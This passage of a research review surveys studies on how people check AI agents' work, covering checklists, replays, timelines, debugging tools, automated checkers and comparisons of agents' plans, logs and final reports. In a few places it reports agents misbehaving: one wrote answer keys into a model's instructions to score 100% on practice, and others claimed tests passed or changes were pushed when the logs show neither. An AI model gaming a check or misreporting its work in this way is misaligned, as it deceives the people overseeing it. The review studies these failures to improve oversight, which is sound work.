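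The rise in confidence is more worrying. People who accepted wrong answers went from a little below "moderately confident" (4 on the researchers' scale) to almost "quite confident" (5). This is false reassurance as defined earlier, but the evidence is thin because the interval only just excludes zero and rests on 22 verdicts, some of which must have come from the same people.

The confidence ratings also became less informative. With the ordinary history, participants were 1.4 points more confident when they accepted a right answer than a wrong one, but with the checklist they were very slightly more confident about the wrong ones. A user with doubts about the aquarium passes might check the ticket page again before paying. If the checklist removes those doubts, it could make the final decision worse even when the user's first verdict stays the same.

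The time saving is also uncertain and limited to caught errors. Participants caught errors about 41 seconds faster on average, but the interval for that difference includes zero. They took about three and a half minutes to accept a right answer with either display. Because most answers from a good agent are right, catching errors faster wouldn't save users much time overall.

Detection rates may have been equal because many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which would have helped them with either display. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. Participants also tended to check the easy things, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. In the aquarium example, a user who checked this way would confirm only the part of the answer that was never in doubt.

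All the participants in the three studies worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents. Eight of the twelve in the second study had also taken part in the first. The participants may have been better than most people at reading a long technical history, and more aware that agents make mistakes, so other users may detect fewer errors. The controlled study used only one agent and four different wrong answers. The checklist might work better or worse on other kinds of error.

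*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) produced a similarly modest result with a different study design. Its 16 participants used Pista, an agent whose steps users can inspect and redirect, and a more ordinary spreadsheet agent. They found Pista significantly more helpful and detected slightly more issues per session with it (2.12 compared with 1.75). Success rates were 53% with Pista and 50% with the ordinary agent. People like being able to see and control the steps, but neither study found that this made their final results much better.

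### What a green check mark stands for

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green check mark even when the agent wrongly reported meeting it. This was a fair imitation of a product that summarises the agent's text automatically, but the mark added no evidence. It repeated the agent's claim in a form that people associate with a completed check.

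For the aquarium task, one requirement might be to find the ticket price for a five-year-old. If the agent writes that it couldn't find the price and used an estimate, the list can show a question mark and add the estimate to the assumptions. This is an improvement over leaving the admission in the middle of a long history. In the second study, one participant praised the list because it showed "what it seemed to be unable to find". But the list highlights only the gaps that the agent mentions. If the agent writes only that the youth price is $35, the requirement turns green, even if that price is an estimate.

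Users could also judge the list by its plausibility, as they had judged the flowchart. One participant in the third study said that the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, and therefore felt that the results were correct. But the agent, or whoever wrote the list, could understand the question well enough to list sensible requirements, and the answer could still fail to meet them. Another participant distrusted the marks because they made the agent seem "100% confident".

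The researchers suspect that the green marks contributed to the false confidence, but they didn't test the list without them. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating evidence from verdicts in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They had 162 people check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw three passages that a search program had picked out, and a third saw a language model's explanation.

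The explanations shown to the third group, like the green check marks, looked more independent than they were. Participants had read that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it was correct or not, but the researchers had prompted the model to justify the answer. Even so, it sometimes produced arguments against a wrong one.

Irons and colleagues report how often people accepted the answers and how often their verdicts were correct. Since 30% of the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers caught is approximately:

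share caught = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance rate) ÷ 0.6

| Shown with the answer | Time per correct verdict | Answers accepted | Accuracy | Wrong answers caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | 85.7% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 64.7% | 83.1% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | 80.8% | 41% |

Overall accuracy and confidence did not differ significantly between the three groups. But people who saw the explanation missed more than half of the errors, while the other two groups missed about a quarter or fewer. Their accuracy stayed up because the explanation also made them accept nearly all the right answers. This real experiment shows the same pattern as the invented example at the start of the report, but with a much larger drop in detection.

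However, people who saw the passages rejected more of the right answers than people who saw the full article, about 16% compared with 9% by the same kind of calculation. A few paragraphs may not contain enough to confirm an answer that summarises a whole article. Still, the results favour showing people a small amount of original evidence over telling them what to conclude from it. The linked checklist did both, but a user in a hurry could read the marks without opening the screenshots.

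A check mark would be more informative if it came from a separate check of the evidence. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built a checker that writes the requirements from the user's request alone, before it examines the agent's actions. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each requirement, examines the most relevant ones, and gives them priority over the agent's claims. In a further pass, it looks for things the user didn't ask for, such as an extra item in the cart.

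The important figure for a user is the false positive rate, the share of failed runs that a checker passes as successful. Rosset and colleagues found rates of at least 45% and 22% for two older checkers, compared with 1–8% for theirs. A display that took its green marks from the first older checker would mark nearly half of the failed runs as successful. A checker with an 8% rate would have passed about two of the 24 wrong answers in the checklist study, whereas participants accepted 11. The runs were different, so this comparison only illustrates how much the source of the mark matters.

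Writing good requirements is also difficult. Language models often invented conditions that the user never set, then marked the agent down for failing to meet them. In a checklist shown to users, such a condition could put a red X beside a good answer. Rosset and colleagues built their checker to evaluate and train agents, and did not test whether seeing its verdicts helps people make better decisions.

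### What the history leaves out

Two of the four wrong answers in the checklist study left something out. In one, the agent was asked for the highest-rated Isabelle Adjani film that met certain conditions and reported that no film qualified, although one did. In the other, it was asked which members of Apple's board had not held top executive positions when they joined, and it named one person instead of three. The failed recipe searches had the same problem.

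Omissions are hard to find in a history because it lists only what the agent did. A reader can open one screenshot to confirm that the named board member belongs in the answer, but to confirm that nobody else does, they have to check every other member, and the screenshots may not cover them all. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study could check "certain facts if they're right or wrong" but had to trust that the search was complete. A participant in the second study pointed out that citations lead the reader down the same path the agent took.

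An action history can include the directions an agent didn't pursue and still make them hard to find. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied runs in which an agent worked on a research question for an average of 84 minutes. In each run, the agent put off about 22 possible directions and ruled out another six, on average. These were all in the ordinary chat history, but participants often couldn't find them, and the researchers call them "effectively invisible". Atlas draws the run as a tree, with branches for the directions the agent followed and those it didn't.

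Fourteen researchers reviewed one agent run with Atlas's tree and another with a chat window and a document viewer. All of them preferred Atlas for understanding what the agent had decided and why, and their median rating for this was 6.0 out of 7 with Atlas, compared with 3.8 without it. One participant noticed that the agent had tested only two of the four or five hypotheses it proposed, and chose the untested ones for follow-up experiments. Thirteen of the 14 also reported a lower workload with Atlas. The study included no planted errors and didn't score participants' judgments, so it shows that Atlas made rejected options easier to see, but not whether it made people better at recognising bad decisions.

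A tree can't show an option the agent never considered, such as looking at a second ticket site. For this reason, four participants in the checklist study expected to need a search engine to confirm that nothing was missing. The checker built by Rosset and colleagues might also have trouble with these omissions, since its evidence comes from the agent's own screenshots. A second search that starts from the user's question, without following the first agent's path, would be more likely to find the missing film.

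### When users change their minds about what is right

All these detection rates depend on which answers the researchers counted as right, and users don't always agree. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and considered this "probably good enough". Others added menu items once they saw what the restaurant offered, or asked for a different format once they saw the file. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) calls this criteria drift, Shankar and colleagues' earlier term for how people's standards change as they see a model's output.

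A list of requirements written before the run can't reflect these changes, so the user may see a row of green marks for a request that no longer describes what they want. Participants asked to be able to edit the requirements and assumptions and have the agent act on the edits, which would let them use the checklist to continue the work as well as review it.

Criteria drift also makes the assumptions list difficult to evaluate. The controlled study used questions with one official answer, which usually followed the easiest path through a website. For a question about shipping prices, for example, the official answer assumed a business address because a residential one required ticking another box. Participants didn't actually have a parcel to send or a family to take to the museum, so they had little reason to object to an assumption. Three still disagreed with some assumptions, and several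 participants expected the list to be more useful in everyday life than in the study. They may be right, since a parent who lives in Washington would see at once that "non-resident" is wrong and could correct it without reading any of the steps.

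## Replays and timelines of finished runs

A parent who wants to know where a $35 youth ticket price came from has to go back to the agent's run. A replay is supposed to make that possible, but the word can refer to three different things.

A replay can be a recording, such as the screenshot the agent took of the ticket page. It can also be the page itself, reopened with the same date and filters so that the user can click around in it. Or it can be a new run that the user starts from an earlier step, perhaps with a changed instruction. Only the recording shows what was on the screen at the time. A reopened page shows what the website displays now, and a new run shows what the agent does on another attempt.

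### Choosing which moments to show

Few people will watch a whole recording, so a person or a program has to choose which moments to show. Researchers studied this problem with game-playing agents before language models could use a browser. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) used short video summaries to show people how well an agent played Ms. Pac-Man. The agents had learned through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. For each action it could take, such an agent estimates a Q-value, the total future reward it expects if it takes that action now and then carries on as usual.

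HIGHLIGHTS calculates the importance of a state *s*, meaning one moment in the game, as the gap between the best and worst of these values:

importance of *s* = highest Q(*s*, *a*) − lowest Q(*s*, *a*), over all actions *a* available in *s*

Three states with invented values show what this picks out:

| State | Best action | Worst action | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor, ghosts far away | 510 | 495 | 15 |
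| Ghost close behind, one way out | 400 | 20 | 380 |
| Already trapped between two ghosts | 20 | 18 | 2 |

A summary limited to one moment would show the ghost close behind the agent. The formula measures how much the agent's choice of move matters, so the clip might show the agent escaping or getting caught. The formula gives almost no weight to a position where the agent is already trapped, because no move helps by then. A viewer would see the cause of the trouble if the agent had recognised the danger earlier, when it still had a choice.

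In the experiments, each agent played 50 games and the software kept five important moments. It showed each moment in a clip of 40 consecutive game states, mostly from before the moment itself, because a single frame is hard to interpret without context.

Amir and Amir trained three agents for different lengths of time, so they knew which ones played better. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, earning ten cents for each correct choice. The odds of choosing the better player were about 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. For example, someone who would be right 60% of the time with random clips would be right about 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS.

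The worst summaries showed the first clips from the games. These clips misled viewers in what should have been the easiest comparison, possibly because the best player took more risks early on. Someone who watches an agent open a few sensible websites and then stops watching also sees an unrepresentative sample.

When people compared the medium- and long-training agents, they chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people who watch a short summary think it is sufficient because they don't know what it left out.

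Important moments can also be repetitive. In a second experiment, with 48 people, a new version compared each moment with the most similar clip already in the summary and kept the more important of the two. This made room for different situations, and people became better at telling apart the two weakest players, the hardest comparison.

### Later studies of summaries

Even a varied summary can hide the difference between two agents. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that agents of very different ability may act alike in the states HIGHLIGHTS selects, and proposes showing the states where the agents choose different actions.

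In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested a similar idea with people who corrected an agent's moves in a simple grid game. After each round of corrections, the software proposed an updated agent, which could be better or worse than the old one. Some participants saw the two versions side by side on the board where the versions' scores differed most. They were better at judging whether the update had helped, especially when it had made the agent worse. Participants who didn't see this comparison tended to assume that their feedback had improved the agent.

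The researchers needed two versions of the agent and a way to score them in order to choose that board, but a user with a single answer about aquarium passes has neither. A product could run the agent twice and show where the runs differed. This might draw attention to a guessed price, though Solomon and colleagues did not test it.

Text is another alternative to clips. In *From Actions to Words* (2025), 192 people compared HIGHLIGHTS videos with summaries written by a language model, and 75.5% preferred the text. But the text did not make them significantly more accurate on any of the three questions that asked them to match a summary to the right agent, and it made them more confident on one. Some participants liked the text because it explained the agent's actions, but one summary described an agent as frequently checking for walls, and none of the experts who reviewed that description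 agreed with it.

Researchers have also added explanations of individual decisions to summaries of an agent's behavior. Reward decomposition splits the reward an agent expects into its sources, such as points for eating ghosts, and shows them as bars. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) reports that adding reward decomposition to a summary improved people's performance, while saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that influenced the agent, helped less. Participants in the studies in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) had to rank an agent's priorities. The bars showed those priorities almost directly, so they may help less when users have to judge something else.

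Most of this research tests whether people can judge an agent's general skill or habits. A user with a finished run needs to know whether one particular answer is right, and even a skilled agent can get it wrong. The formula also can't be applied directly to language-model agents, because they don't normally calculate a value for every possible click.

Even if they did, the values would be the agent's own. Amir and Amir warn that a weak agent may not identify the moments people would consider important. An agent that assigns similar values to finding the youth price and estimating it would rank that moment low, and the summary would leave it out.

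### What screenshots can prove

The important frame may come long before the end of a run. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes software that checks the work of agents that operate computers and phones. In one case, an agent had to choose a nearby park and gave an answer that read well, but a map from 18 steps before the end showed a closer park. Two of three automated judges still passed the run.

In another case, an agent edited a document or image and every judge was satisfied with the finished export, but an earlier preview frame showed the text at the top, although the user had wanted it centered. In both cases, the recording contained the evidence, but a user who looked only at the last screen would have missed it.

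Some errors leave no visible trace. One agent was supposed to record a single video but recorded three clips. It claimed to have finished, and two other checking methods passed the run, but the phone's media store showed the extra clips. In another run, an agent queued songs in the right order, but both methods marked the run as a failure. Only the music app's database could confirm that the agent had succeeded. More screenshots would not necessarily have helped, because the relevant facts were in stored data.

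These examples suggest that a replay tool should show the frame behind each important claim as well as the final screen, and query the app or website directly when no frame shows whether the claim is true. Software found them, so they don't show how often people would notice the same things.

### Reopening the page the agent saw

A screenshot also can't show anything outside the frame. If it shows the cheapest apartment at the top of a list, the user can't scroll down or try another filter. An ordinary link lets the user do both, but it may open the page without the agent's search settings.

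HANSEL, a tool by Zhang and colleagues, picks out the useful pages from a run and reopens them as live web pages with their settings restored. Only about three of the 12 steps in a typical run contained evidence, so choosing the pages is a large part of the tool's work.

The software first turns the agent's log into a standard list of steps, each recording what the agent saw, its reasoning, its action and the web address. It treats consecutive steps at the same address as one page. GPT-5.4, a language model, then uses the user's question, the agent's answer and the list to select the smallest set of pages needed to trace how the agent reached the answer. It also copies the exact text or setting that matters on each page.

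HANSEL opens the selected pages in a built-in browser and repeats the agent's clicks, scrolling and filter choices to restore what the agent saw. It then highlights the relevant text and settings in red. Users can view several pages side by side in a grid or go through them in order.

One agent, for example, had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. It correctly applied the student filter and sorted the results by price, but it searched in Highland Park. With the page restored, a user could see the wrong location, change it and get the right list without setting up the search again.

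Zhang and colleagues compared the language model's choices with the evidence pages in their 96 hand-marked runs, in which the agents had visited 497 pages in total. The model selected 227 pages, of which about 182 were evidence pages, so its precision was 80.2%. It missed about 29 of the 211 evidence pages, so its recall was 86.3%.

About 84% of the highlighted passages were valid. Some of the others did not appear on the page because the language model had mistaken reasoning for page content. A user who can't find a highlighted passage on the page may be confused, but that is probably better than seeing a plausible quotation with nothing to check it against.

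### Faster checks and more confidence

Fourteen people used HANSEL for four tasks and an ordinary interface for another four. The ordinary interface showed the agent's answer and links to the pages it had visited. Both interfaces included the full list of steps. One task was the family membership question for the Seattle Children's Museum, which this time specified that the family lived in Washington.

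Half of the agent's answers were wrong, and participants had up to five minutes to submit the right one. Someone could notice an error and still fail to correct it, so the figures for wrong answers don't measure how often participants detected errors.

| Measure | HANSEL | Ordinary interface |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for correct submissions | 130 seconds | 168 seconds |
| Perceived effort, from 1 to 7 | 2.89 | 4.39 |
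| Correct submissions overall | 82% | 75% |
| When the agent was right | 96% | 89% |
| When the agent was wrong | 68% | 61% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 6.05 | 4.82 |

The time saving is fairly convincing. It was nearly the same when the researchers included incorrect submissions, so it doesn't come from excluding people who rushed and got the answer wrong. Participants also reported significantly less effort on the tasks they got right.

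The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Each interface had 28 trials with right answers and 28 with wrong ones, so the seven-point gain in each case is only two extra correct submissions. HANSEL may well help people repair errors, but this study is too small to show it.

Participants saved time with HANSEL largely because they repeated less of the agent's work. With the ordinary interface, they often switched between the answer and a separate browser, and sometimes repeated the agent's sorting and filtering step by step. They never left the tool in half of the trials they got right with HANSEL, compared with two of 42 with the ordinary interface.

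Participants also searched less independently with HANSEL. In ten of the 42 correct trials with the ordinary interface, they began in a separate browser, while nobody did so in the correct trials with HANSEL. Starting in a separate browser takes longer, but it can lead users to a page the agent never visited. The accuracy results show no sign that searching less independently led to more mistakes, although the researcher's presence and the instruction to submit correct answers may have made participants more careful than usual.

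The higher confidence is harder to interpret because people using HANSEL also submitted slightly more right answers, so some of it may have been justified. Zhang and colleagues don't separate confidence in right submissions from confidence in wrong ones, so readers can't tell whether the tool falsely reassured anyone. In interviews, some participants said they used the pages as a starting point for their own checks. Others mainly confirmed that the agent had taken the expected actions, without checking whether it had carried them out correctly.

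Participants rated the ability to interact with the pages 4.64 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.36 for the list of steps. Given this result, developers should hesitate before adding more text to an action history. However, the study took place partly over remote control, and six people opened pages in a separate browser because the built-in one was too small to read.

### When the important page is missing

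Even with a recall of 86%, one missing page can be enough to mislead. The 29 missing pages could have affected up to 29 of the 96 runs (30%), if each came from a different run. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many runs were incomplete.

A page can also be missing when the extractor works as intended. HANSEL is instructed to find the pages that led the agent to its answer, whether or not they prove it correct. Omitting a page that contradicts the answer therefore counts as a success if that page played no part in producing the answer.

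Suppose the agent sees a youth price of $25 on the aquarium's website, loses track of it, and later takes an old price of $35 from a travel blog. HANSEL would then probably reopen the blog and highlight the $35. The user can confirm that the blog gives this price and that the agent multiplied it correctly. Nothing on the screen shows that the agent had already seen the right price, so checking the evidence carefully could make the user more confident in a wrong answer.

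The user study did not really test this risk. Two of the wrong answers came from bad sorting or filtering, and the other two from misjudging what was on the page or searching in the wrong place. Users have a good chance of spotting such errors on the pages the agent used. A stronger test would leave out the decisive page for some participants and measure how many noticed.

A missing page can warn users that the agent did not look up its answer. In one run, an agent named the closest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum from its own knowledge. HANSEL would have no evidence to display, so users could see at once that the answer was not looked up. The warning is much weaker if the agent guesses one price out of four, because users see pages for the other three and have to notice that one is missing.

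Developers could make omissions easier to find by listing the pages the extractor rejected, with a short reason for each. A label such as "official ticket page, not used in the answer" would show the parent where to look. The list would add some reading, but far less than the full history would.

Live pages are also imperfect evidence because they can change after the run. If the aquarium raises its prices, the reopened page may contradict an answer that was right at the time. A dated screenshot beside the live page would let the user tell whether the website changed or the agent made a mistake. Repeating the agent's clicks to restore a page is safe only for actions such as sorting a list, so no tool should restore an order confirmation page by placing the order again.

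### Timelines for long runs

HANSEL's evidence fits on a few pages, but a coding or research agent may work for hours, edit many files and start other agents. Users then need to find the relevant part of the run before they can inspect it.

Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) built VibeTrace for this purpose and describe it in *From Watching to Steering*. It works with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and shows each part of a task as a card containing a chain of actions. Different icons mark actions such as reading a file, editing code or asking the user a question. The size and opacity of each icon indicate how long the action took and how much text the model processed. Failed actions are red. Selecting any action opens the matching part of the conversation.

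The researchers took ten excerpts from real coding sessions and wrote one multiple-choice question about each. The questions covered what the agent had done, where an error occurred, or what caused it. Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered half of the questions with VibeTrace and half with OpenCode's ordinary terminal output. With VibeTrace, they got 95% right and took an average of 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the terminal.

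*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. Users can open a desk to see an activity feed that separates the agent's reasoning from its commands and their results. Other views show how the agent spent its time, its terminal output and the files it produced.

Eight people answered questions about two agent runs, using AgentGUI for one and the Hermes Dashboard, the agent's existing display, for the other. The runs lasted between 19 and 40 minutes, and each had 14 or 15 questions on topics such as what the agent did, which files it wrote and how long it spent on different parts of the work. Participants took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. Accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, though one score of 50% lowered the dashboard's average.

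AgentGUI and the dashboard contained the same kinds of information, so people probably answered faster with AgentGUI because of how it organized that information. For example, the dashboard gave the time of each message, while AgentGUI drew the durations on a chart. People answered questions about time 59 seconds faster with the chart, presumably because they didn't have to work out the durations themselves.

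### Looking up a fact and noticing an error

The results for timelines look much better than those for most of the displays in the earlier studies, but participants had an easier task. They knew from each question that there was something to find, and in the AgentGUI study the researchers also told them where the relevant information was. This is a reasonable way to test whether a display is easy to search, but not whether someone reading the same run without a question would realise that anything was wrong.

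| Display | What participants had to do | Accuracy with new display | Accuracy with older display |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeTrace | Answer a multiple-choice question about an excerpt | 95% | 76% |
| AgentGUI | Look up facts, with guidance on where to find them | 93% | 80% |
| HANSEL | Submit the right answer without knowing whether the agent was right | 82% | 75% |

The gains in the table aren't directly comparable because the tasks, agents and people differed. But they are consistent with the idea that a good layout helps a lot when people know what they are looking for, and less when they first have to suspect a problem. For example, a parent who assumes the agent looked up the youth price has no reason to check where it came from, even though they could probably find the answer quickly in any of these displays.

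One of the AgentGUI runs would make a good test. The agent had to improve the instructions for a model that answers medical exam questions. The agent wrote the answers to the practice questions into the instructions, which was against the rules of its task. With those instructions, the model scored 100% on the practice questions but only 42% on the final test.

A user who saw only the practice score would think the agent had done very well. The timeline would show the agent editing a file and running a successful test, as it should. To find the problem, the user would have to open the file and recognise the answers. Zhao and colleagues tested how well people answered specific questions. They could instead have shown people this run and asked whether they would accept the work.

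VibeTrace's red marks are similarly limited, because they show that an action failed but not whether the result is wrong. In one example, a user noticed three red marks in a long research task. One came from a search service that had temporarily refused a request, and later searches worked normally. The other two mattered, because the agent lacked a tool for writing files and never produced the web page the user had asked for.

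The user found the cause by opening the failed actions and reading the final summary. That is a benefit, especially compared with searching through terminal output. But when an agent copies the wrong price or chooses the wrong park, usually no command fails. Users who learn to look for red first may assume that a timeline with no red means the result is right.

AgentGUI also includes an automated manager, a language model that breaks the task into criteria and checks whether the agent's history and files meet them. If something is missing, the manager can send the agent back to work. In a test that required an agent to produce 15 files from invented patient records, a single audit by the manager raised the completion rate from 44% to 78% for one of the small models. The scoring program checked only that the files existed, so the audit may be good at catching unfinished work but not errors.

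### Starting again from an earlier step

A timeline may show where a run went wrong without showing what would have fixed it. VibeTrace lets users go back to an earlier action and start a new branch from there. One user had asked for a simple meal-suggestion app, and the agent chose the colors and visual style without asking. The user returned to just before the agent began building and told it to settle the design first. The agent kept the earlier discussion about features, asked several questions and produced a version the user liked better.

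Epperson, Fourney and colleagues studied this kind of replay more closely in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025). Their tool, AGDebugger, is for developers who work with teams of agents. It saves the agents' state before processing each message between them.

In AGDebugger, a developer can edit an old message and restart the run from there. The tool restores the saved state and creates a new session that shares the history up to that point. An overview shows the sessions as parallel columns, so the developer can see where the edited run begins to differ.

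AGDebugger restores an earlier state only approximately. For an agent using a browser, it saves the web address and scroll position, but not everything running inside the page or on the website's servers. It therefore relies on the agent to look at the page again before continuing.

The researchers tested AGDebugger with two questions that their agents consistently got wrong. One asked how many at-bats the Yankees player with the most walks in 1977 had that season. The other asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from east to west. The failed runs contained 71 and 90 messages, and each run totaled more than 6,000 words.

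In the first part, six people looked for errors in both runs, using AGDebugger for one and a version of it without resets or the overview for the other. They described the errors equally well with both. They spent most of their time reading, and first tried an edit about ten minutes into the fifteen. Five of the six still preferred AGDebugger, mainly because they could edit a message and see what changed.

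In the second part, eight other people received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer one of the runs to the right answer. Two succeeded. The eight made 24 edits, and 14 of these added more specific instructions, such as telling the browser agent to sort the table by walks before reading the first row. They rated the ability to reset 4.9 out of 5, the highest score of any feature.

That rating makes more sense for a tool that helps people investigate than for one that reliably repairs runs. Participants said that changing a message and watching the effect helped them understand the agents. But they all knew from the start that the answer was wrong and had the correct one, so the study can't show whether re-running helps people notice an error. With such small groups, it also gives only a rough idea of how often they can fix one.

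Both successful participants edited messages near the beginning of the run. Later edits often seemed to have little effect, perhaps because the long history before them had more influence on the model. One participant eventually added an instruction in capital letters telling the agent not to summarise the whole page. Participants also needed to know how the agents worked. Some asked the browser agent to visit three sites at once, which sounded reasonable but failed because the agent could handle only one task per instruction.

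Even when the answer changes after an edit, the edit may not be the reason. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so restarting without the edit might also have succeeded. If an agent gets a task right in 30% of restarts, a useless edit will appear to work about 30% of the time, but three times in a row only about 3% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. The agents in the study had consistently failed their tasks, so luck is a less likely explanation for the two successes, but Epperson and colleagues still recommend running the same edit several times.

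Users who don't know the right answer could also restart an agent several times and compare the results. If three runs give three different savings on the aquarium passes, at least two must be wrong, unless the agent made different choices, such as the date of the visit. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because the runs may share a mistake. More runs of Magentic-UI would probably have repeated the non-resident price and made that price look more reliable.

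Restarting also doesn't undo the agent's earlier actions in the outside world, so an agent that reaches the same step again may send a second email. Before a new run starts, the software should show the user which actions it can't undo, and it should block the agent from repeating them without approval.

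## Whether plans and reports match what the agent did

An inaccurate display can't help people judge an agent's work. A developer can read every word of a final report and still accept untested code if the agent wrote that the tests passed but never ran them. Most of the studies so far tested whether people notice errors. Several large studies from 2026 instead examined how often the agent's own text matches the log, mostly for coding agents.

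### Three records of one run

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the stated plan, the log and the final report in SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while working on their own code. The log can be used to check the plan and the report because the agent doesn't write it.

Because prose is hard to compare with a list of commands, the researchers translated each record into a sequence of action types. READ means opening or searching files, WRITE means creating or editing them, EXECUTE means running commands or tests, and NETWORK means fetching something online. Two other types cover managing tasks and everything else.

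The formulas below use the longest common subsequence (LCS) of two records. This is the longest series of actions that appears in both in the same order, even if other actions come in between.

divergence = 1 − (LCS of plan and log ÷ number of planned steps)

omission = 1 − (logged actions that match a claim in the report ÷ all logged actions)

repair = (LCS of report and plan − LCS of report and log) ÷ number of actions in the report

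Suppose an agent plans to read a settings file, edit it, run the tests, and check a library's website for known problems.

| Record | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Plan | READ, WRITE, EXECUTE, NETWORK |
| Log | READ, READ, WRITE, READ, WRITE, EXECUTE, READ, WRITE |
| Final report | WRITE, NETWORK |

The first three of the four planned steps appear in the log in the right order, so divergence is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. Only the reported edit matches a logged action, so the final report leaves out seven of the eight logged actions and omission is 7/8 = 0.875. Both reported actions appear in the plan but only one appears in the log, so repair is (2 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5. A positive repair score means that the final report matches the plan better than it matches the log. Here, the agent reported a website check that it had planned but never made.

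### What the sessions showed

On average, final reports referred to 9.4% of the actions in the log. When a language model tried to reconstruct from the final report alone how many actions of each type the agent had taken, it scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents left 28% of their planned steps undone, and divergence averaged 0.36.

The first two figures mostly reflect how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so a report of that length has to omit at least 55 of the 59 actions, or 93%. The median share omitted was 95%. The reconstruction score has a similar limit, since a reader who correctly inferred one action from each of four claims would score only 0.13. Few people would want a final report that listed all 59 actions, and neither figure measures whether agents left out anything important.

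Developers were as likely to later change or remove the agent's code when it had departed from its plan as when it had followed it (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). A departure from the plan is therefore not an error in itself. However, later changes are only a rough sign of error, because developers also rewrite working code and overlook mistakes.

It also isn't always clear which plan the agent departed from. In 535 sessions, the agent wrote both a task list and a plan in ordinary prose, and the two had little in common. Agents typically wrote the task list early, based on the user's request, and the prose plan after they had read some code. A user who approves the task list may never see the prose plan.

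### Do final reports drift back to the plan?

Repair increased with divergence, with a correlation of 0.55. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that when agents abandon their plans, their reports move back towards those plans. This would be a serious problem for plan previews, because a user who compared the final report with the approved plan would find a reassuring match when the agent had done something else.

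However, part of this correlation follows from the formulas. If the log contains the whole plan in order, it also contains everything the report has in common with the plan, so repair can't be above zero when divergence is zero. More generally:

repair ≤ divergence × number of planned steps ÷ number of actions in the report

In the example, this limit is 0.25 × 4 ÷ 2 = 0.5, which equals the score. The highest possible repair score rises with divergence no matter how the agent writes its reports. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three records and the relationship barely changed, but that doesn't remove the limit. A better check would be to give each session a report of the same length from another session and see how much of the correlation remains. The drift may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

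### When leaving the plan helps

The SWE-chat sessions show what happened when agents departed from their plans, but not what would have happened with a different plan or none. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program for fixing software bugs, with four language models. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code, and check the fix. The researchers put the plans in the agent's prompt, so the agent did not write them and no user approved them.

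Their compliance score is the cube root of the product of three numbers: the share of planned phases the agent carried out, the share it carried out in the right order, and a penalty for kinds of work outside the plan. An agent that finds the code, edits it and stops gets 0.5, 0.5 and 1 (no penalty), for an overall score of 0.63.

All four models fixed more bugs with the standard plan than with no plan, and repeating the plan every five steps helped further. Removing only the instruction to reproduce the bug or to check the fix generally did more harm than removing the whole plan. But a shortened plan led DeepSeek-R1 to issue badly formatted commands that ended hundreds of runs early. Some of the harm from bad plans therefore came from formatting errors that other models might not make.

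The agents often departed from their instructions, sometimes sensibly. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing the bug when the problem was easy. When the plan put fixing the code before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small usually still reproduced the bug first, which suited how that model worked.

Each model also fixed some bugs only when it had no plan. With the standard plan, the agent had written an incorrect test for the bug and kept changing the code, unsuccessfully, to pass it, but without the plan it skipped the test and fixed the code. Liu and colleagues warn that the models might have seen some of these solutions in training. Still, *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes the unplanned work in successful runs as apparently productive, even though those runs followed the plan more closely overall than unsuccessful ones.

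A display that marks every departure in red would therefore raise many false alarms. If the plan includes a promise not to touch the customer database, the user should hear about any breach, but an extra look at a settings file rarely matters.

### False claims next to real work

Comparing individual claims with the log revealed the clearest mismatches in the SWE-chat sessions. One agent reported "All tests pass," but its log contained twelve actions, all of them either file reads or commands that searched the text of the test files, so it had never run a test. Another agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code, but its log ended with a status check and contained no push.

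The formulas would probably miss the false claim about tests, because running a test and searching a file both count as EXECUTE. Catching it requires comparing the claim with the specific commands. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model for many of these comparisons and then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model found support for 66 claims, while the human coder found support for only 36. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model found support for the agent's claim and the human coder did not.

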